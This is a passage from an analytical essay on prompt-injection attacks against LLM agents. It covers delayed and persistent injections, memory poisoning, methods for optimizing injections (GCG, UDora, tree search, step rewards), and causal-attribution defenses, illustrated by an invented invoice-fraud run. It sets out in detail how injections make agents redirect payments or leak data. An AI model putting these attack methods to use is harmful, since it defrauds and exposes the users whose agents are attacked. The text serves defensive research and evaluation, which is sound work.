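*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how an injection arrives from how long its influence lasts. It defines a cross-session attack as one whose influence survives in the system's stored state, enters a later session's context and affects the agent's actions there.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced a shorter delay in an AgentDojo run. The agent read a calendar entry with an injection telling it to forward the user's email to an outsider. It looked up a contact and proposed the calendar event the user had asked for, and only then tried to open the unread email. Such delays were uncommon. In most AgentDojo runs, the injection could affect the agent's next action.

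### Removing the planted text

We can separate these cases by imagining that we delete the planted text from the agent's context after step k and let the agent continue. If the harm still follows about as often as before, the influence now comes from the agent's own words or stored data. Otherwise, the agent still needed the text.

In the invoice example, deleting the planted comment after step 2 lets the agent process the invoices as usual. Deleting it after step 3 may change little if the agent has already written a firm plan. After step 4, the new bank details are on file, so deleting the comment no longer protects the company.

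Further deletions can separate a plan from stored data.

| What carries the influence | Delete the planted text | Also delete the agent's reasoning | Also restore the stored data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text in context | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Agent's plan | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Stored data | Harm | Harm | No harm |

In practice, both the injected text and the plan may contribute, as when the harm follows in 50 percent of reruns with the text and 30 percent without it. The tester also has to find every copy of the text, including any that a tool stored and returned. Deleting the text can itself change the agent's behavior, because earlier reasoning that refers to a missing comment may look suspicious to the agent. For a conditional injection, the triggering event has to occur in every rerun, or the tester may credit the deletion with preventing harm when the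 trigger was simply absent.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) uses a version of this test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with files on the user's computer. One task exposes the agent to the injection. The next starts in a fresh container with the files from the first task but none of its conversation, so any remaining influence must come from the files. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) uses a weaker criterion, counting an attack on an agent's memory as persistent if it still works after k unrelated tasks without a new injection. Meeting this criterion alone doesn't show whether the influence came from memory or from old text still in the conversation.

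*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how much an agent's reasoning after an injection contributes to a later attack. Its defense cleans suspicious tool outputs and has the agent decide again. Attacks succeeded in 0.29 percent of cases on average when the defense also blanked out the agent's reasoning since the injection, compared with 1.75 percent when it left that reasoning in place. Kim and colleagues explain that an agent can propose the harmful call again because its earlier reasoning still justifies it. The difference is small, but the defense intervenes when the agent proposes a sensitive action, so a plan may have had little time to develop.

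### When the text leaves the context

An agent's context is limited, so in long runs the software may cut old messages or have the model replace them with a summary. Suppose it cuts the invoices after step 4. The agent's later decisions then no longer depend directly on the injection x, and their scores drop out of the gradient:

∇J(x) = E[R(τ) · (∇log p(a₃ | h₃) + ∇log p(a₄ | h₄))].

The formula still gives the injection credit for the theft, because R covers the whole run. A tester might instead take the gradient of log p(a₇ | h₇), the log-probability of the final payment, with the rest of the run held fixed. This gradient is exactly zero, because x is no longer in h₇. The tester would conclude that the wording of the injection doesn't matter, even though the injection caused the loss.

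Keeping the invoice in context doesn't fully solve this, because the gradient at step 7 would then favor wording that makes the agent more willing to pay, but the attacker needs wording that gets the bank details changed at step 4.

A summary adds one more decision by the agent, with its own score, because the injection can affect what the agent writes in it. Let z stand for everything that survives the cut, meaning the summary, the rest of the context and the stored data. If the injection can affect later steps only through z, then

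J(x) = Σ P(z | x) V(z),

where V(z) is the probability of harm from that point on. In the earlier invented example, V is 0.8 if the agent has changed the bank details and 0 if it hasn't. V doesn't depend on the original wording, so a tester can estimate it once and reuse it for every injection that leads to the same z. This shortens the credit assignment problem, but a new injection may produce a summary that the tester has never seen.

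Summarizing can also end an attack by leaving out the planted text, or it can make the attack harder to notice. If the summary keeps "the supplier has new bank details" but doesn't mention that this came from an invoice comment, an unverified claim looks like something the agent has established.

### Reasoning that stops or strengthens an attack

Each step between the injection and the harm gives the agent a chance to notice a conflict. It may see that the account number in the comment doesn't match the company's records, ask the user, or go back to checking the invoices. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing what caused an agent's behavior, includes an example in which the agent recognizes that an add-on skill is harmful and refuses to run it. In another example, the agent completes the user's task despite an injected instruction in a tool output.

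Reasoning can also turn a weak suggestion into a firm plan. A comment might only mention that a supplier has changed banks. The agent infers that the payment would fail unless the supplier's bank details are updated, adds the update to its task list, and carries it out. This makes it hard to tell which step was the first deviating action.

Injected text can return to an agent's context without changing its behavior. In a student project at Stanford University, an attacker model learned to plant false facts in the memory of a simulated finance assistant. In 96.5 percent of 600 trials, the planted memory was among the five that the assistant retrieved when a user later asked a related question. The assistant used the false value in only 53 trials, or 8.83 percent.

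Success varied a lot between facts. It was 24 percent for the size of a paycheck and 0 percent for a budget goal, although retrieval was high throughout. The high retrieval is unsurprising because the students trained the attacker partly on whether the assistant retrieved the memory. The assistant was fooled less often when it had account data to compare with the memory (6.8 percent, against 10.7 percent without), but chance could explain the difference. The experiment leaves out much of a real attack, because the attacker wrote directly into the memory and success meant a wrong answer from a small model rather than a harmful action.

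### Instructions that an agent stores and follows later

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates for instructions planted in an agent's files. Its benchmark, ClawTrojan, contains 339 attacks and 23 controls in simulated workspaces modeled on OpenClaw. Each attack is spread over several steps that look harmless individually. For example, one file may require a certain section in every report, and another may define that section as the contents of a private file. When the user asks for a report, the agent copies private text into a shared document.

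With no defense, GPT-5.4 did what the attacker wanted in 95.5 percent of the malicious steps. Every malicious step succeeded in 89.1 percent of the attacks on GPT-5.4, compared with 76.7 percent for GLM-5.1 and 74.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By contrast, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack when Tan and colleagues tested it on parts of AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

These numbers don't show that delay makes an attack more likely to succeed. Each ClawTrojan step starts from a prepared snapshot that already contains the earlier contamination. The full-chain rate is therefore the share of attacks in which every step worked separately, not the probability that a single run gets through all of them. While building the benchmark, Tan and colleagues also tested each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it didn't produce the expected result. They didn't do this for the older benchmarks, so the contrast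 partly reflects how they selected the attacks. The results do show that strong models often follow planted instructions once these look like part of the workspace.

Tan and colleagues argue that a defense has to check what the agent stores as well as what it does. They call the last chance to prevent an attack the "last intervention point". In the invoice run, that point comes just before the payment at step 7, but stopping the change at step 4 would also protect next month's payment.

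Tan and colleagues' defense, DASGuard, tracks where text came from and blocks or cleans changes that would turn outside text into standing instructions. It reduced the attack success rate per step to 15.8 percent, while the best of the six other defenses they tested left it at 74.3 percent. Without the labels that record a text's source, the attack success rate rose to 92.7 percent, so nearly all of DASGuard's benefit depended on them. DASGuard had a false positive rate of 13.0 percent on clean and borderline tasks, and Tan and colleagues haven't yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

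### Tracing harm back to its cause

A defender who finds the money missing faces the same credit assignment problem as the attacker, but starts from the harm. The payment at step 7 is easy to find in the logs, but the decision that redirected it came earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the step where an agent carries out the harm is usually not the step where it decided to. Language models asked to find the responsible step reach a best accuracy of about 14 percent on the Who&When benchmark.

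Shah's alternative, counterfactual re-execution, changes one step, runs the agent again from there, and checks whether the failure still occurs. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes on the steps of failed runs and scores each one's causal responsibility. Other methods look for the cause during the run, before the agent acts. *AttriGuard* (2026), for instance, classifies each proposed tool call by whether the user's request supports it or untrusted content drives it.

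#### CausalArmor

CausalArmor, the defense by Kim and colleagues, runs its test when the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending or writing something. For each piece X of the context C, it measures how much X supports the proposed action Y:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

Suppose the agent proposes a tool call that changes the bank details. The probability of this call is 0.20 with the full context, 0.16 without the user's request and 0.001 without the altered invoice. The request scores log(0.20 / 0.16) ≈ 0.22, and the invoice scores log(0.20 / 0.001) ≈ 5.3. Because the invoice influences the call far more than the request does, CausalArmor cleans the invoice, blanks out the agent's later reasoning and has the agent decide again. A smaller model computes the probabilities, which saves time and works even when the provider doesn't reveal the agent's own probabilities.

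CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87 to 3.65 percent on DoomArena, where an attacker model reads the conversation and adapts its injections. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.57 to 70.96 percent.

#### AgentSentry

Zhang and colleagues test the agent after every tool output. Their system asks the model for its next action under four conditions, without executing any of the proposed calls:

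| | Original tool output | Cleaned tool output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | What the agent is about to do | Would it still do this? |
| Probe in place of the request | What the tool output tries to make it do | Does that disappear? |

The probe checks whether the tool output is meant to direct the agent and identifies which passages to clean. If cleaning them removes both the agent's proposed action and the one found by the probe, the system treats the injection as the cause. It then continues the user's task from the cleaned context. In the calendar example, cleaning removed the attempt to open the email but left the contact lookup and the new event. The system also looks for trends over three successive tool outputs and records suspicious actions that the agent hasn't yet taken.

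With the defense, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max. Without a defense, average success rates ranged from 26 to 39 percent. Ordinary tasks took 2.2 times as long with the defense. Results from these three models provide little evidence about newer agents.

Because AgentDojo contains few long delays between injection and harm, Zhang and colleagues built 96 more test cases with delayed triggers, poisoned memory or influence spread over several sources. Eleven attacks (11.5 percent) succeeded against their defense, which became less effective as the delay grew. By comparison, 37 succeeded against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard.

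AgentSentry's own developers made the comparison. They also found that attacks against CausalArmor succeeded an average of about 12 to 13 percent of the time on AgentDojo, far above the 0.29 percent that Kim and colleagues reported across their experiments. The two groups used different models and attacks, so CausalArmor's near-zero rate may not hold in other settings.

Of the 96 attacks, 48 were designed to make the agent send an authorized message to the right person, but with information it should never have collected. The final call looked normal, and the deviation appeared only as a trend over earlier steps. Seven of these attacks succeeded against the full system, and 43 succeeded when the researchers turned off its trend detection.

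The invoice run has a similar problem. Either defense could catch the change of bank details at step 4. By step 7, removing the injection from the invoice doesn't change the agent's action. It still makes the same payment to the same supplier, and the money goes to the attacker because the supplier's record already contains the changed bank details.

#### CausalTrace

Mothukuri and Parizi's *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (2026) represents the whole run as a graph. Their system, CausalTrace, links two steps when the earlier one supplies data to the later one, passes trust to it, or changes something that makes it possible. It then uses the graph to estimate whether the harm would have occurred if the injection had been blocked. In one example, a user asks for a reaction to a GitLab issue, and a hidden instruction on the page leads to the creation of an access token, which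 the agent sends to the attacker.

This representation suits the invoice run because it can link the change at step 4 to the payment at step 7. But if the graph lacks that link, the payment will look unrelated to the injection. The abstract of *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* reports strong detection performance on a mix of benchmark, semi-real and real runs, but gives no figures.

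### Where causal attribution fails

Deleting one passage at a time misses passages that can substitute for each other, just as deleting single messages does in a multi-turn jailbreak. If two altered invoices carried the same injection, both would look irrelevant, because deleting either one would leave the other in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may spread their influence over several passages to weaken the signal from each.

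Deleting groups of passages can reveal passages that substitute for one another, but ten passages have 1,023 possible groups. Some tests exclude such cases. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the prompt for the tested models states that every query has exactly one source, so a high score there wouldn't show that a model can handle two sources.

In the opposite case, every part is necessary for the harm. *The Devil is in the Context* describes an attack on the coding agent Devin in which one web page led the agent to set up a server exposing its files, and another led it to open that server to the internet. Removing either page would have prevented the leak, so deletion would assign full responsibility to each.

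Random reruns can mislead here too. If an injection causes the harm in only 8 percent of runs, a single harmless rerun after deleting it is very weak evidence that the injection caused the harm.

The defender wants to know whether this particular loss would have happened without the injection. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) explains how this counterfactual question differs from an ordinary rerun, which draws new random noise after the change. Computing a true counterfactual means first inferring which noise could have produced the observed run, then applying the change while keeping that noise. For an agent, this would require controlling the model's random draws and everything random in its tools.

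Comparing rates can still answer much of the question. Suppose the true rates of harm are 80 in 1,000 runs with the injection and 1 in 1,000 without it. Then at most 1 of the 80 harmful runs would have ended in harm anyway, so at least 79 depended on the injection. Estimating such rates takes many runs, which is too slow for a live defense.

AgentSentry instead uses one deterministic replay per condition, which avoids most of the noise but doesn't measure how often the agent would act differently under normal sampling. In a separate OpenClaw test, AgentSentry failed to raise an alarm in seven of 120 attacks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute one of those misses to variation in the model's output.

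When an injection's influence passes through stored data, the defender also needs records from the earlier session. *AgentTracer* (2026) searches old logs for the tool call that created or changed the suspicious file or memory. In an exploratory test, it found the injection point in more than 85 percent of 45 cross-session attacks. Its tracing works less well without a record of the agent's reasoning. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that for an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a stored fact before sending an email. The defender can see this pattern only if the agent reads its memory through observable tool calls.

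A false fact is harder to remove than an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentSentry defense against 19 attacks designed to get around it. The two that succeeded both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. An altered invoice could do the same by listing the attacker's account as the supplier's new one, leaving the defense no instruction to remove.

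## Substitute objectives, including the first deviating action

Scoring an injection by whether the money is gone at step 7 requires a full rollout, and the result is noisy and usually a failure. Attack optimizers therefore tend to maximize a surrogate objective, which takes less compute to evaluate and should rise and fall with J(x). The table lists five such objectives.

| Surrogate objective | What it computes | What has to run | What it ignores |
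| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of a fixed reply | How likely the agent is to begin with a chosen text | One model pass per candidate | Other ways to begin, and the rest of the run |
| Target in the agent's reasoning | How likely a tool's name is at chosen points in the agent's own reasoning | One response, then one pass per candidate | The call's arguments and all later steps |
| Judge's score of the first response | A language model's rating of how far the agent is going along with the attacker | One response and one judge call | Whether the agent finishes, or starts later |
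| First deviating action | How often the agent does something it would not have done without the injection | The run up to that action | Whether harm follows |
| Step-level rewards | The final outcome plus points for progress | The whole run | Whether the progress leads anywhere |

### The likelihood of a fixed reply

GCG's loss, −log p(t | x), measures how unlikely the agent is to begin its next message with the target text t. In the invoice example, t could be an announcement that the agent will change the supplier's bank details. But in that run the agent looks up the suppliers before making the change. An injection that leaves step 3 unchanged and works at step 4 would get a poor score, because the loss is measured at step 3 and the announcement comes at step 4.

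Hofer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often when its target was an announcement than when it was the exact tool call, even though the tool call is closer to the harm. On Qwen3-4B, with a reduced set of tasks, it succeeded in about 13 percent of runs with the announcement and about 5 percent with the tool call. The gap was smaller when they counted a task pair as broken if any of four attempts succeeded, at about 35 percent for the announcement and 30 percent for the tool call. They explain that a tool call takes many tokens and that small syntax errors break it. A surrogate therefore has to be something the search can improve, and being close to the harm doesn't guarantee that.

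### Targets placed in the agent's reasoning

A fixed target text is also a problem for agents that reason before they act. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, point out that models and system prompts produce very different styles of reasoning, so no single opening suits them all. Their method, UDora, builds its target from the agent's own response. It runs the agent once, finds the places in the response where the name of the attacker's tool would fit best, and inserts it there. It then changes the injected text to make the name more likely at those places, runs the agent again, and repeats this until the agent calls the tool by itself.

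On InjecAgent, the better of UDora's two versions succeeded in 93 percent of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77 percent for GCG with a fixed reply. On Ministral-8B, the rates were 72 and 50 percent. The paper's headline figures of 99 and 97 percent are less comparable because they count a case as a success if any of UDora's settings succeeded.

One exception supports the explanation about reasoning. On AgentHarm, where the user makes the harmful request, GCG succeeded against Ministral in 99.4 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues note that this model tends to write the tool call straight away, even when prompted to reason first. A fixed target reply works well when no reasoning comes before the tool call.

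UDora's success check covers little more than its objective does. On InjecAgent, an attack succeeds if the agent decides to use the attacker's tool. Data theft takes two actions, but UDora considers only the first, so an attack would count as a success even if the agent fetched the data and never sent it. On WebShop, an attack succeeds if the agent clicks on the attacker's product, even if it doesn't buy it.

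In one demonstration, UDora attacked an email agent running on GPT-4o and optimized for the call that fetches the user's recent emails. The agent fetched them and then sent their contents to the attacker. The harm followed the first deviating action here, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

UDora also builds its target from a single greedy response. Xu and colleagues tested the final attacks with random sampling instead. On AgentHarm with Llama, the better version of UDora succeeded in about 62 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent in the original paper. The searches in the two papers also started from different text, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

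### A judge's score of the first response

In the tree search that Hofer and colleagues adapted, a GPT-5-mini judge scores each injection from 1 to 10. The judge reads the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it, and the agent's first response. Its instructions call for a high score if the agent takes any step toward the attacker's goal or commits to doing so, even if more steps remain.

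A graded score lets the search compare injections before any attack has succeeded. An agent that hesitates scores higher than one that refuses, so the search can select the injection that caused the hesitation, whereas the trajectory objective would score both responses as zero.

But the judge receives only that response, so it would probably give the invoice injection a low score for the supplier lookup at step 3.

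### Step-level rewards

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model for multi-turn jailbreaks. Unlike the surrogates described so far, which replace the final outcome, it keeps that outcome and adds intermediate rewards.

Earlier methods rewarded each message according to how harmful the reply was. Xiong and colleagues object that an opening message can look harmless and still be essential. They found that in successful attacks the harmfulness of the replies jumped only at the last turn, so it gave almost no information about the earlier turns. The replies' similarity in meaning to the original harmful request rose steadily over the conversation in successful attacks but not in failed ones.

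They also inserted extra messages into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages raised the final reply's average harm score, but very harmful ones lowered it far below its original level because the target model started refusing.

The method turns these findings into two rewards for the message at turn t of a conversation with T turns:

- r₁ is 0 if the target refuses, and otherwise the harmfulness of its reply.
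- r₂ is (t / T) · similarity, where similarity compares the reply with the original request.

Training then uses the advantage

Aₜ = A(outcome) + λ · A(steps, from t onward),

where λ sets the weight of the step rewards. The second term adds up the standardized rewards from turn t to the end, so a message also gets credit for the progress that follows it.

| Rewards used in training | Success rate against Gemma-2-9B |
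| --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 65.39% |
| Outcome and r₁ | 75.50% |
| Outcome and r₂ | 70.43% |
| Outcome and both | 77.75% |

The benefit depended heavily on the target. Adding both rewards raised the success rate by about 12 points on Gemma and 5 on Mistral, but by only 1.4 on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen. Llama gained less than Mistral even though it was harder to attack with the outcome reward alone, so step rewards did not simply help more where success was rarer.

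Adding rewards also changes what the attacker maximizes. A conversation that stays close to the topic but never produces the harmful answer still earns reward. Keeping the outcome reward in the sum limits this problem. The success rates above count only harmful answers.

An attacker makes only one move, the injection, so the rewards would have to go to the target agent's steps. A tester could give points when the agent looks up the supplier, changes the bank details and prepares the payment. The lookup and the payment also occur in normal runs, so rewarding them would do little to separate effective injections from ineffective ones. Most of the useful signal would come from changing the bank details, the first deviating action.

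### What counts as a deviation

Identifying the first deviating action requires comparing an actual run with a hypothetical one, so the definition needs some changes before a tester can apply it.

Clean runs of the same task can differ. One looks up all the suppliers at once, and another looks them up one by one, so a difference from a single clean run doesn't prove that the injection caused it. A tester can instead call an action deviating if it would be very unlikely at the same point in the run with the injection removed. Estimating that probability takes reruns. If the agent takes some harmless action in 5 percent of clean runs, a sample of 20 clean runs has a 36 percent chance of not including it, and the tester would then wrongly blame the injection. False alarms also add up over a run. If each of the six decisions after the invoice has a 2 percent chance of being harmless but unusual,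 the tester will flag about 11 percent of clean runs.

**An action can be innocent by itself.** Suppliers do change banks, so updating the bank details is sometimes part of the job. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic agent runs, including 1,500 in which legitimate content resembles an attack. These cases fooled the language model used to screen the data. Agents have similar trouble. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of social engineering against web agents, they often overlooked malicious actions that fit the workflow, while their safety training worked better against explicit requests for sensitive data.

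**The deviation can lie in an argument.** If the altered invoice lists the attacker's account and the agent pays it, the tool, sum and timing are the same as in a normal run, and only the account number differs. "Action" therefore has to mean the call together with its arguments. Hofer and colleagues describe a similar case with GPT-5, in which the planted text looked like an ordinary bill. The model remarked that the account number seemed odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's payment details in its plan. Many arguments also vary harmlessly. Two clean runs will rarely word an email identically, so the tester has to compare the arguments' effects rather than their wording.

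**There may be no unusual tool call.** The injection might lead the agent to skip the check at step 5, and a definition based on actions taken doesn't cover an omission. The harm can also be in what the agent tells the user. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) separates attacks that aim only to change the agent's answer from those that change something in an application. With up to 64 attempts per task, answer-only attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 81.43 percent of tasks and state-changing attacks on 28.52 percent. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 40.57 and 7.90 percent. A tester who watches only tool calls would miss many of the successful attacks on these two models, so the final message has to count as an action too.

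Even with these repairs, labeling a run step by step can be awkward. AgentDrift labels every step, for example as "benign", "injection point" or "hijacked", and a run with delayed execution contains exactly one hijacked step. In the invoice run, two steps could be called hijacked, the change at step 4 and the payment at step 7, which serves both the user and the attacker. The run fits the scheme only if the payment counts as benign.

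AgentDrift also treats a run as compromised as soon as one step serves the attacker, even if the attack goes no further. A simple classifier using surface features detected 88.0 percent of the runs in which the agent permanently switched to the attacker's goal, but only 23.1 percent of those with delayed execution and 8.2 percent of those in which the agent took one or two hijacked steps and then returned to the user's task. A single open model generated all the runs to specification, so we can't tell from them how common each pattern is in practice.

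### Deviation rate and completion rate

Suppose a tester has settled on a way to flag deviations. Let d(x) be the share of rollouts with a flagged deviation, and c(x) the completion rate, the share of those rollouts that go on to the intended harm. Let e(x) be the probability that a rollout ends in harm with no flag. Every harmful rollout either has a flag or doesn't, so

J(x) = d(x) · c(x) + e(x).

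In the earlier invented example, the agent changes the bank details in 10 percent of runs and completes the theft in 80 percent of those. No other route leads to the loss, so its probability is 0.1 · 0.8 + 0 = 0.08.

An optimizer that uses the first deviating action as its surrogate maximizes d alone. To see when this ranks two injections A and B correctly, subtract one objective from the other:

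J(A) − J(B) = d(A) · c(A) − d(B) · c(B) + e(A) − e(B).

If the completion rates c(A) and c(B) both equal c and the e terms are negligible, the right side becomes c · [d(A) − d(B)]. If c is above zero, the injection with more deviations is then also more harmful.

"Negligible" is a hard condition to meet when few attacks finish. If c is 0.10 and the deviation rates differ by 5 percentage points, the first part of the difference is only half a percentage point, and an equally small difference in unflagged harm can cancel it. The size of e itself doesn't affect the ranking, since equal amounts of unflagged harm cancel out.

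Completion rates don't have to be exactly equal either. With e at zero, A is more harmful than B whenever

d(A) / d(B) > c(B) / c(A).

The ranking fails if B's advantage in completion is larger than A's advantage in deviation, as in this example:

| | Deviation rate | Completion rate | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection A | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Injection B | 20% | 50% | 10% |

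A causes three times as many deviations as B, but B is five times as likely to succeed once the agent has deviated. In the invoice case, A might be an insistent demand that often gets the bank details changed but makes the agent suspicious when it prepares the payments. B might look like routine paperwork, which the agent usually ignores but has no reason to stop following once it has acted on it.

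With more data, an optimizer using the surrogate would more reliably choose A, the less harmful injection. By the same test as before, distinguishing A's 60 percent deviation rate from B's 20 percent takes about 20 rollouts of each injection, and those rollouts can stop at the deviation. Distinguishing A's 6 percent harm rate from B's 10 percent takes about 720 full rollouts of each. The surrogate would therefore clearly favor A long before the trajectory objective could show that B is worse for the company.

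If both injections had the same completion rate of 20 percent, their rates of harm would be 12 and 4 percent. Telling those rates apart would take about 176 full rollouts of each injection, while the surrogate would give the same ranking with 20 short ones.

A jailbreaking result in the UDora paper resembles the reversal. On AgentHarm, a fixed template made Ministral refuse fewer harmful requests but lowered the attack success rate from 81.8 to 66.5 percent, because the model more often failed to call the required tool. An optimizer that minimized refusals would therefore have kept the template.

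### How much completion rates vary

Testing the surrogate directly would require d and c for a large set of competing injections, which no study in this literature reports. Most of the available evidence compares agents and settings, and the completion rate varies greatly across them.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite results from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, in which simple injections diverted the agents in 17 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16 percent. So at most about 19 percent of the diverted runs reached the goal in the setting where 86 percent were diverted, while almost all of them could have in the setting where 17 percent were.

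Some runs stop because the agent isn't capable enough. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that models that do poorly on the user's tasks often fail at the attacker's too, even after the injection has worked on them. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, 111 of 149 failed attacks on one web agent were refusals. The other 38, about a quarter, came from timeouts, page elements that didn't respond, and steps the agent carried out wrongly.

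*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests agents that act in the physical world. GPT-6 Astra's overall attack success rate rose from 72.22 percent at low reasoning effort to 94.29 percent at high effort. The model never refused, so refusals can't explain the difference. The pattern was much weaker for injections, where success stayed between 81.82 and 90.91 percent across all five models and settings.

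Other runs stop because the agent waits for the user. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in the reported trials with the default system prompt. In the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions it considered underspecified. The experiments therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A developer's choice of prompt can evidently change how many attacks finish, even when the injection stays the same.

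### GCG and tree search on 80 task pairs

Hofer and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of two surrogates in agent runs. They paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings, for 80 pairs in total. GCG optimized the likelihood of a fixed announcement, while tree search (TAP) used a judge's score of the first response. Both methods were then evaluated with AgentDojo's check of the environment after the full run.

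| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | Hours per optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, one known task | 23.0% | below 1% | 1.5 |
| GCG, many tasks | 24.1% | below 1% | 21.9 |
| TAP, one known task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |

TAP did better in less time and without access to the model's weights. GCG's figures for GPT-5 come from injections optimized on open models.

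The two methods also search differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a judge's score is a better surrogate than a fixed reply. GCG replaces individual tokens and tends to produce gibberish around the attacker's instruction, whereas TAP has GPT-5 write fluent text. TAP's success depends heavily on the model that writes the text. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 and the judge stayed the same, TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6 to 36.6 percent for known tasks, and from 45.2 to 10.7 percent for many tasks, where it was less than half of GCG's rate.

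Optimization also does not account for all of the success. Plainly stating the attacker's goal worked in about 25 percent of runs in the Slack setting and 20 percent in banking, but almost never in the workspace and travel settings.

A separate experiment kept GCG's loss for choosing among candidates but proposed the replacement tokens at random. On the Slack and workspace tasks, random proposals succeeded in about 33 percent of runs and gradient-guided ones in about 25 percent. When at least one success in four attempts counted as success, the rates were about 67 and 50 percent. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the loss is too irregular for its gradient to be a good guide to which tokens to try. The result is less informative about the surrogate loss itself, since both versions used it to choose among candidates.

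### Judge error or attacks that stall

The earlier comparison of the judge with the final check found no misses, but a precision (the share of approved attacks that really succeeded) of only 52.3 percent on Qwen3-4B and 29.4 percent on GPT-5. In the terms of the decomposition, the judge's approval is the flag and its precision is the completion rate. Since the judge missed nothing, e was zero for these injections, although the search had already favored injections that act early. Multiplying the approval rates by the precision gives

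0.98 · 0.523 ≈ 0.51 and 0.20 · 0.294 ≈ 0.06

as the shares of attacks that succeeded.

Hofer and colleagues attribute the low precision to poor calibration and expect that a better judge would improve the search. But the judge is instructed to reward a first step, so some of its "false positives" may be correct reports of attacks that stalled later. The published numbers aren't enough to tell judge errors from stalled attacks, but they do bound the possibilities. If every false positive on Qwen3-4B was a judge error, only 51 percent of the attacks caused a deviation, all of which succeeded. If they were all stalled attacks, 98 percent caused a deviation and about half of those succeeded. For GPT-5, the share of deviations that ended in a successful attack could be anywhere from 29 to 100 percent.

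Stalls probably make up a substantial part. GPT-5 often answered an injection by asking for more details, and the judge is instructed not to penalize an agent that shows intent but asks for confirmation first. No user was there to confirm, so such a run would fail the final check. The final check is also stricter about arguments. As *Render Before Reading* points out, an agent fails this check if it attempts the attacker's transfer but sends the money to the wrong account.

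The search probably added judge errors. It stops when an injection's average score passes a threshold, so it keeps injections that the judge overrated along with those that deserved their scores. The 98 percent approval rate on Qwen3-4B partly reflects this selection, and the same judge might be more accurate on injections that weren't optimized against it.

Someone with the transcripts could settle the question by checking, in a sample of approved attacks that failed, whether the agent had taken any action for the attacker. With 100 transcripts, the estimated share of stalled attacks would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The answer affects how to fix the search, because a better judge would remove the judge's errors, but the search has to look beyond the first response to tell which attacks will stall.

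### Whether a first deviation is enough

Someone defending an agent has good reason to measure the first deviating action, even with unlimited compute for full rollouts. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details because an invoice told it to has already failed. If the theft then falls through because the agent mishandles the payment form, the company was lucky, and a more capable model may not make that mistake. Liao and colleagues warn of this risk for agents that operate computers. In their end-to-end tests, attacks succeeded 83 percent of the time against Claude 4.5 Opus, and still succeeded 50 percent of the time against the newer Claude 4.6 Opus, which has stronger defenses.

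A check of the final state can also discard useful information. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, criticizes yes-or-no checks for missing attacks that partly succeed, and recommends evaluating the agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions.

The decomposition adds a mathematical reason, because the completion rate c can't exceed 1 and J(x) is therefore at most d(x) + e(x). If a strong optimizer searches for the highest deviation rate and never gets above 1 percent, then for any injection the search covered, flagged deviations lead to harm in at most about 1 percent of runs, whatever the completion rate is.

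The bound is much less useful when deviations are common. A deviation rate of 60 percent is compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 60 percent, apart from unflagged harm, and the defender can't use it to decide which injections to fix first. The bound also leaves out e, which covers altered answers, skipped checks and anything else the flag misses.

Training a defense on the results carries a similar risk. Suppose the developers train the agent until it ignores all the injections with the highest deviation rates. In the example above, this would remove injection A and leave B. The highest deviation rate would fall from 60 to 20 percent, but the highest probability of harm would still be 10 percent.

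## What these measurements say about real attack risk

Suppose a company pays for a test of its invoice agent. The testers run an attack optimizer for a week, and the best injection it finds sends money to the wrong account in 1 percent of runs. The company concludes that the agent is safe. This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The optimizer was strong enough to find what a capable attacker would find.
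- The objective it maximized rises and falls with actual harm.
- The tested runs are about as long as real ones.
- A real attacker gets no more attempts than the test allowed.

Let J* be the highest probability of harm an attacker could achieve against this agent with any injection within reach. The test measures J(x) only for the injections its optimizer found, so the true value of J(x) for the best of them is a lower bound on J*. A high success rate therefore proves that the agent is vulnerable under the test's conditions, but a low one doesn't rule out a much higher J*. Rerunning the same injection doesn't rule that out either, because it only makes the estimate of J(x) more precise.

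### How strong the optimizer was

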